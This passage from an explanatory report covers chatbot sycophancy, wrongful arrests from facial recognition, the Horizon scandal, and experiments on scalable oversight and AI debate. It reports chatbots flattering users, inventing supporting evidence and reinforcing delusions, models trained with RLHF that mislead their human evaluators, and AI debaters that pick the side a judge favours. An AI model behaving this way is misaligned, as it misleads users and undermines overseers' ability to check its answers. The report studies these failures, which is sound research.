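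This suggests that a chatbot which has endorsed a delusion tends to keep endorsing it, even if the user has moved on. But the study was not an experiment, and Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to run one. A shared topic could produce some of the same pattern, because a long discussion of telepathy will contain delusional messages from both sides regardless of who influences whom.

These logs also cannot show how common such episodes are. The participants came forward because they had suffered harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. To find out whether flattery distinguishes these conversations, researchers would need to compare them with logs from heavy users of the same chatbots who were not harmed.

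*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT over more than 1,000 conversation turns and found that the GPT-5 version reinforced delusions less than the GPT-4o version. But the GPT-5 version was still sycophantic: it tended to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and it rarely pushed back.

### How flattery can mislead a perfect reasoner

It is tempting to think that only irrational people could fall into such a spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that a person who follows Bayes' rule perfectly can do so too. In their example, a woman isn't sure whether vaccines are safe and starts with even odds. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of her conversation with a chatbot has four steps:

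1. She voices an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she just said, and makes it up if necessary.
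4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report raises or lowers her odds that vaccines are dangerous by a factor of 1.5. A single report that they are dangerous raises her belief from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to say so in the next round and to hear more such reports. Once these reports outnumber the reassuring ones by 12, she is over 99% sure.

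Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Users very rarely became 99% sure of the false belief when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot sycophantic in only one round in ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled users, but less often, because its inventions didn't follow what the user had said.

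### Why the truth and a warning are not enough

Forcing the chatbot to report only real evidence helps, but it can still choose which evidence to report. When the woman says that vaccines are dangerous, each of the two pieces of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting her, so there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that the chatbot has at least one supporting piece to report. The table shows the chance, under the model's assumptions, that the chatbot's next report supports the false belief. Both sycophantic chatbots in the table flatter her in every round.

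| Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic but truthful | Sycophantic and free to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

If a user is undecided, a chatbot that flatters her using only true reports is no worse than an impartial one. But once she is more than about 71% sure of a false belief, most of the flattering chatbot's reports support that belief, even though all are true. An impartial chatbot's reports would mostly support the truth, however sure she was.

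Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how often it is. Far fewer of these users were misled. But when a chatbot that could invent evidence was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, it still misled more of them than an impartial chatbot did. Above 50%, its flattery was easier to notice. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts was even better at misleading these users, perhaps because selected facts look more like honest evidence than inventions do.

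When a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user, it may be flattering her, or she may be right and the evidence keeps showing it. She could check by arguing the other side and seeing whether the chatbot agrees with that too, but she does this less often as she becomes surer.

But the risk to this ideal user is small. She understands exactly how the chatbot might flatter her, so Bayes' rule guarantees that she becomes 99% sure of a false belief in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Real people who have read a warning have no such guarantee. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who continued to spiral into false beliefs even after they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery.

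In another way, the model is too pessimistic, because it assumes the user's only source of information is the chatbot. Most people can also ask a doctor or a friend. But Torres, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026) make a similar argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and test it on people. They assume that a chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world. If a population of Bayesian users doesn't realise this, its average belief in each hypothesis stays where it started, so the group learns nothing. Yet each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis they began with.

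In the experiment, 557 people tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think first of something narrower, such as "increasing by 2". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in that guess from 0 to 100, and saw a new sequence. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with different instructions for each group.

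| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "increasing by 2" and then saw 8-10-12 had no reason to doubt the guess, while someone who saw random even numbers found out at once that it was wrong. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise them, and 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than praise.

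The puzzle was abstract, and nobody had a stake in the answer. Somewhat more people also dropped out of the random-sequence group before giving a final confidence rating. But the gap between that group and the default group was large and appeared after only three rounds.

### When the strange answer is right

Sometimes an AI system finds something people have missed, and they are wrong to dismiss it. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that one commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous for its brilliance.

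Two games later, Lee found an unexpected move of his own, and AlphaGo replied with more moves that looked like mistakes. This time they were, and it lost. A spectator who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's strangest moves were its deepest would have been wrong, because no one could tell from a move's strangeness alone whether it was an insight or a malfunction. Winning a game also doesn't prove that any particular move was good.

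Mathematics has a more decisive test. Suppose an AI writes a proof of a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, even a mathematician who distrusted AI and had thought the conjecture false would have to accept the result. People still need to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended conjecture, but that is much easier than judging the proof.

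In the Bayesian model of the chatbot and the fire, people's beliefs about the fire stopped affecting their trust in the chatbot once they knew the truth. A proof checker has the same effect, and could have helped Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. It would have rejected a flawed proof however much he and his chatbot agreed. Someone who thinks a company is suppressing the truth has no equivalent test, especially if they believe anyone who could check is part of the cover-up.

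### What makes this reaction more likely

None of these experiments directly measured whether people thought a machine had found something hidden, so the table lists what seems to encourage that belief and how strong the evidence is.

| Condition | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The output is welcome or already believed | Experiment: people found favourable predictions more valid. Case: Torba and Grok |
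| The machine seems to have powers that people lack | Interviews about false profiles, and a correlation with paranormal beliefs. No experiment varied this belief |
| The person can't see how the machine reached its answer | Interviews only |
| The person suspects censorship | The Grok case and calculations. No experiment |
| The chatbot keeps supporting the person's view | Experiment: confirming examples raised confidence in wrong guesses. Cases: the 19 users' logs. Also simulations |
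| Nobody can settle the question in a way the person accepts | Bayesian models, and the contrast with checkable proofs. No direct experiment |

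## What happens when institutions treat a system's output as fact?

A user who mistakes a chatbot's error for a discovery usually suffers most of the harm, but when police officers or prosecutors make a similar mistake, someone else can go to jail. People in institutions also pass a system's answer on to colleagues, who may never learn where it came from or how doubtful it was. Both problems occurred in the United States, where police arrested people after false facial recognition matches, and in Britain, where the Post Office prosecuted branch managers over money that was missing only in its accounting system.

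### How a face search produces a suspect

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of an unknown person into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for faces in a database, and lists the most similar faces. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, explains that each comparison gets a similarity score. A score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person. At most one person on the list can be the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

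The size of the database matters too. The Florida system in this case, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose that only one innocent person in a million would score 93% or more against a particular blurry photograph, and that each image shows a different person. About 38 innocent people would reach that score. Even if the culprit also reached it, each of the 39 would have less than a 3% chance of being the culprit.

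The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in another wrongful-arrest case reports that James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, said facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. That figure was his impression, not a test result. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but that nobody has independently tested it the way police typically use it.

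### The case against Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. The investigating officer searched booking photographs and the sex offender registry but didn't find a suspect. In December, a sergeant at another agency told the officer that facial recognition had produced "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The complaint alleges that the facial recognition search used photographs taken by phone of a computer screen showing surveillance footage, in which the man's face was turned and partly in shadow.

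The officer phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, the officer replied, "I'm convinced it's you." These are the complaint's allegations about the rest of the evidence:

| Evidence | What the officer did with it |
|---|---|
| The restaurant's manager called the man a regular customer | Left it out of the warrant application, along with the distance to Dillon's home |
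| Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around that date | Left it out |
| Dillon denied everything and described his scar | Left it out |
| The man had apparently ordered online or through an app, which could have identified him | Never asked for the records |

Some of this evidence was weak, since guilty people also deny crimes and a driver can miss the plate readers. But a man is unlikely to be a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from home, and a judge who knew about this might have refused the warrant.

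The officer seemed to have strong support, because the manager picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, while police choose the other photographs in a lineup to look like the suspect. An innocent lookalike will therefore tend to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup does.

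Suppose an officer thinks a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty, and a witness would pick a guilty suspect from a lineup 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 20% of the time, a pick raises the probability of guilt to 80%. If an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit and be picked 70% of the time, a pick raises it to only 53%. An officer who treats the lineup as independent confirmation counts much of the same evidence twice.

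Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports the police's position that facial recognition was not the only reason for the arrest, because two witnesses had also identified him from photographs. The complaint describes only one such witness, the manager, who had been busy during the incident. A second witness who saw the same lineup would have seen the same lookalike.

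Dillon's case resembles the laboratory results in two ways. The officer had no suspect when the match arrived, much like the people in the film experiments, who almost stopped saying "I don't know" once a chatbot offered an answer. He then had a belief to defend, and contrary evidence made little difference.

### Rules that didn't prevent it

Jacksonville Beach's police rules already described facial recognition results as "strictly investigative leads", but according to the ACLU of Florida, they didn't explain what officers had to do to corroborate a match. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a facial recognition result is neither a positive identification nor probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest.

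The Washington Post found 23 police departments with records detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. Fifteen had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against department policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In the flight simulator experiments, too, telling students they must check an automated aid's instructions made no difference to their errors.

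The checks police skipped were often simple. Yu and Wessler note in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos that the suspect lacked, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over a case in North Dakota. She alleges that police there had no corroborating evidence, McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

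Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. A trained image examiner in Michigan wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates and later described in detail how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched the thief's. The Washington Post also cites a 2012 study of fingerprint examiners, who were more likely to declare a false match when a computer had put the print at the top of its list.

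### How the doubt gets lost

Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list replied with a facial recognition match. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition software, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the first county's case.

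Officers in those two counties didn't know they were relying on the software, so they couldn't discount its answer even if they were sceptical of such tools. Yu and Wessler add that the police didn't tell the court about the software either.

Police who are confident in a match can also produce new evidence for it. In St. Louis, detectives showed a lineup to a security guard who remembered almost nothing of the attack that had injured his brain. The guard first put Christopher Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. After a detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps, he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later threw out the identification.

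Even a correct match can lead police to arrest the wrong person. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami after facial recognition correctly identified him in a bank's surveillance video. He had gone to the bank to cash a legitimate check, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip.

### How many cases there are

Counts of wrongful arrests differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the US total at at least nine in March 2026. Yu and Wessler named 14 people in April, and the ACLU of Florida counted 15 in June. Neither of the last two counts seems to include Vernau, whose match was correct.

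Two more cases have since brought the total to at least 17. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville whom deputies wrongly accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud. The true total is probably higher, because police rarely disclose that they used facial recognition.

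In Osorio's case, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". But officers can often point to something more, such as a lineup. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, sued the officer who prepared the warrant. She lost because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

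To address this, Detroit and Indiana have barred arrests based only on a facial recognition match followed by a lineup. Detroit's police also run fewer searches. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, and fewer still in 2024.

### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon is conventional accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it to the Post Office, which introduced it in branches across the UK from 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had contracts that made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. But in practice, whenever a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded that they repay the difference. Bugs in Horizon created some of these shortfalls. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as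 theft and false accounting, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself brought.

Belief in Horizon and suspicion of sub-postmasters reinforced each other. Suppose one sub-postmaster in 100 steals, and investigators believe that Horizon shows a large false shortfall in only one branch in 10,000. If nothing else can cause a shortfall, they will be 99% sure that any shortfall means theft. If Horizon really shows false shortfalls in one branch in 100, they should be only about 50% sure. But the investigators won't discover their mistake from their own records, because they record each false shortfall that ends in a conviction as another theft, which makes Horizon appear never to fail and theft appear surprisingly common.

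The Post Office had an explanation for almost anything a sub-postmaster did in response:

| What sub-postmasters did | How the Post Office treated it |
|---|---|
| Blamed Horizon | As an excuse, since other branches supposedly had no such trouble |
| Paid the shortfall | As acceptance that the debt was real |
| Signed accounts that hid the shortfall, so that they could keep trading | As false accounting, and a sign of dishonesty |
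| Complained in growing numbers | As people copying one another's excuse |

Post Office helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. When the Post Office sued him, he couldn't afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a High Court judge found that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton had to pay legal costs of about £321,000 and went bankrupt.

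Jo Hamilton ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire. The Post Office charged her with theft even though its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of it. It dropped the theft charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on condition that she repaid the money and didn't blame Horizon. Her plea then became part of the record that made Horizon look reliable.

In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a Fujitsu document about a bug that caused discrepancies in branch accounts, but Misra's defence never saw it. After the verdict, the lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

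That document suggests that sincere belief does not fully explain the scandal. Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry concluded in the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. The inquiry also found that the scandal may have driven 13 people to suicide.

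### What broke the belief

In 2009, *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters who had complained about Horizon, and the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates helped found a campaign group. An internal Post Office report still defended Horizon the following year, and warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court.

The Post Office eventually brought in forensic accountants, Second Sight, who reported in July 2013 that defects in Horizon had affected 76 branches. They also wrote that they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, and the Post Office emphasised this second finding. In the same month, a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Convicted sub-postmasters didn't learn of this advice until 2020.

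The sub-postmasters finally won with evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's own records of known errors. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust, and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. In 2024, after a television drama made the scandal a national issue, Parliament passed a law overturning most of the remaining convictions.

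### The presumption that computers work

English law had made such a defence harder. From 1984, anyone using a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule. It considered the rule burdensome and thought most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by mistakes in data entry. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

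A defendant can rebut the presumption, but whoever owns or maintains the system usually holds the evidence needed to do so. Castleton and Misra could not inspect Fujitsu's error records, and a false shortfall in Horizon looked just like a real one. Computer scientists have also objected that large programs always contain bugs, and that a bug that appears only in rare circumstances may leave no visible trace.

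Requiring full proof in every case would also cause problems, since prosecutors routinely use breath-test results and phone records. In 2021, a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a compromise. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known errors and how its owners manage them. They would not have to prove that the system was reliable unless this disclosure raised doubts. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. The call for evidence closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law.

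### Belief, incentives and selection

These cases fit the laboratory findings, but they can't show how much of the harm came from belief. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and it stood to lose money and reputation if Horizon was wrong. Police officers are under pressure to solve cases. An official who doubts a system but gains from its output may act exactly like one who trusts it. Similarly, officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal may have shared the algorithm's bias or just followed instructions.

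These cases are also known because they ended in disaster, so they can show that written rules and human checks sometimes fail, but not how often. FACES alone handles over 8,000 searches a month, and there is no public record of how many lead police to the right person, or to a wrong one whom they quickly rule out. The Washington Post found four people whom police in Florence had arrested on uncorroborated matches. By January 2025, one had pleaded guilty to theft and the other three cases were pending. The guilty plea suggests that the match was right, but innocent people sometimes plead guilty, as Jo Hamilton did.

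## How well can non-experts oversee AI when they already have an opinion?

Anyone who looked at Michael Oliver's arms could have seen that the facial recognition match was wrong, because he had tattoos and the suspect didn't. Few chatbot answers are so easy to check. Someone without medical training can often judge a chatbot's account of how a vaccine works only by whether it sounds right, which depends on what they already believed. Researchers call the general problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors "scalable oversight". It affects more than single answers, because companies also use people's judgements to train chatbots.

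### How raters' opinions reach the chatbot

In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Suppose that raters can't check a chatbot's answers, approve of whatever matches their own view, and hold the correct view on 60% of questions. A chatbot that always tells the truth will win their approval 60% of the time, while one that correctly guesses their view and repeats it will win approval every time. Training on their approval will therefore favour the second chatbot.

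*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for the AI company Anthropic. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' preferences, but raters also favoured truthful answers. Other things being equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

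*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes two reasons raters might favour answers that agree with the user. They may like to see a chatbot side with the user, or they may share the user's mistake and sincerely prefer the answer they think is true. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, though this is still a conjecture.

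More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is fairly weak and often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human ratings, using an AI grader to judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

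| Source of ratings | All comparisons | User made a valid factual claim | User made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The worrying figure is 23.4, which comes from people who vote on answers to their own questions. This figure fits the conjecture about self-agreement, but the three projects differed in many other ways, including their instructions to raters.

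Raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented language models after each stage of training: first on large amounts of text, then on examples of good replies, and finally on preferences. Across three tests of each model, sycophancy before the preference stage was at least 92% as high as it was afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small, so larger commercial ones may differ. But if the result holds for them, better raters alone won't eliminate sycophancy, because much of it comes from the text and examples that developers choose.

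Training a model on ratings can also make its mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether computer programs written by a model were correct. They were wrong 31.3% of the time before the model had this training and 45.7% afterwards, although the model had not become better at the task. When researchers trained a model on accurate scores instead of imperfect ones, it misled people far less often.

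### Hearing both sides

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues suggested it in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both methods on people with existing views about COVID-19. They selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. These judges assessed claims that published research could settle, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They said whether each claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

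In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer the researchers had chosen at random. All the AI advisers could cite relevant scientific sources. Afterwards, the judge answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
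|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but 4.7 points for sceptics, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The groups differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. That difference is also uncertain, since a test of whether the two groups responded differently gave p = 0.13.

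The sceptics also started with almost the same accuracy as the mainstream judges, so someone's general view of the pandemic evidently said little about whether they would judge a specific claim correctly. A firm believer in masks might wrongly reject the claim that cloth masks are worse. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with different outlooks, but it is weaker evidence that debate can overcome a firmly held false belief.

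Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those whose confidence was below about 40, but only 33.3% of those whose confidence was above about 70. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the more confident group, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

### What one adviser does to an opinion

The consultancy sessions show how judges responded to a single adviser who agreed or disagreed with them. The last three columns give the share of judges whose final judgments were correct.

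| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | All | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

Rahman and colleagues found that when the consultant opposed the judge's first answer, the judge switched in about 60% of sessions. They write that disagreement often made judges resist, but this figure suggests that it more often persuaded them. Several rounds of argument with citations changed prior opinions quite easily, as they changed beliefs in conspiracy theories in other experiments. Judges switched more often when the consultant was right, but a wrong consultant still talked half of them out of a correct answer.

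Sceptics held on to correct answers better than mainstream judges did, perhaps because they distrusted any single authority. Similarly, people sceptical of AI caught more wrong suggestions in the emissions-checking job.

Consultancy looks bad partly because of the consultant's handicap. It was right only about half the time, so it was less accurate than the people it advised. From the table, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded in the same way to a more accurate consultant, one that was right 70% of the time would have matched debate:

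0.84 × 0.70 + 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.70

Many AI systems are right more often than that on factual questions. The case for debate is therefore strongest when nobody knows how reliable an AI is, or when it might deliberately argue for a false answer. Judges may be more accurate on average with a consultant that is usually right, but they are very vulnerable to its errors.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they might be mistaken. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better.

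### Debates about unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions, such as 3D-printed organs, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each subject, they wrote a true general statement and a false one, then matching pairs of specific claims. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. About half the participants held the false general belief.

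The researchers divided 507 people among five conditions, and each person judged only one case. In the main debate condition, people chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

The gain from debate is larger than in the COVID-19 experiment, but it starts from a lower point. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. Flipping coins would produce at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, while the consultancy group did not. If the poor start was partly bad luck, some of the improvement could have come from judges who guessed both times. The experiment is good evidence that judges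 improved, but weaker evidence that they became much better than chance.

In another condition, people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their first question. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that debates can correct a general misconception.

Carro and colleagues got their best results when they combined several people's answers. With simple majority voting, the share of groups that were right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). These figures come from a reanalysis of answers people gave in other conditions.

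Voting amplifies whatever tendency a group already has. If three people make independent mistakes, their majority is right 65% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only 43% of the time when each is right 45% of the time. A vote is therefore more useful after a debate has moved most people towards the truth. Weighting votes by confidence helps if confident people are more often right. Among people who had read a debate, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

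### When the judge is an AI

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Rahman and colleagues had encouraging results when they gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. It was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without those details.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results from debate. It improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All three are older models, and the first two could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little.

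The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). Both changes were towards the assigned belief, much as the students in the death penalty experiment moved further apart after reading the same evidence. But the model may just have been playing its assigned part. The effect also varied between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate after debates when its assigned belief was false (3.5% to 20.2%).

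AI judges in panels tended to go along with the majority. Panels of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, and when the researchers required three copies to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven judges that combined different models and different assigned personalities. If a company replaces one human rater with seven copies of the same model, all seven may therefore make the same mistake.

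Debaters could also learn to exploit a judge's beliefs. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let AI models choose which side to argue on moral and other subjective questions. They described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with its usual answer, and the models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. Neither of the experiments with human judges tested this danger, because the debaters had to argue for assigned answers.

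### What 58% or 70% accuracy is worth

The two experiments with human judges point in the same direction despite their different designs.

| | COVID-19 experiment | Technology experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 68 people, several sessions each | 507 people in five conditions, one case each |
| Prior beliefs about the subject | Often strong | Mostly weak |
| Debaters | GPT-4o, with scientific sources | Claude Opus 4.5, with no special sources |
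| Judge's part in the debate | Could ask questions | Read a finished debate |
| Right before debate | 63.2% | 41.3% |
| Right after debate | 70.1% | 57.6% |

Judges in the first experiment had higher final accuracy, but they also knew more at the start, so the sources and the chance to ask questions may not be the reason.

Neither 70% nor 58% accuracy would be good enough for approving an AI's answers one at a time. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and an overseer correctly judges 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 answers, the overseer will catch 35 of the 50 errors but also reject 285 correct answers, so about 89% of the rejections will be mistakes. With 58% accuracy, the overseer will catch 29 errors and reject 399 correct answers.

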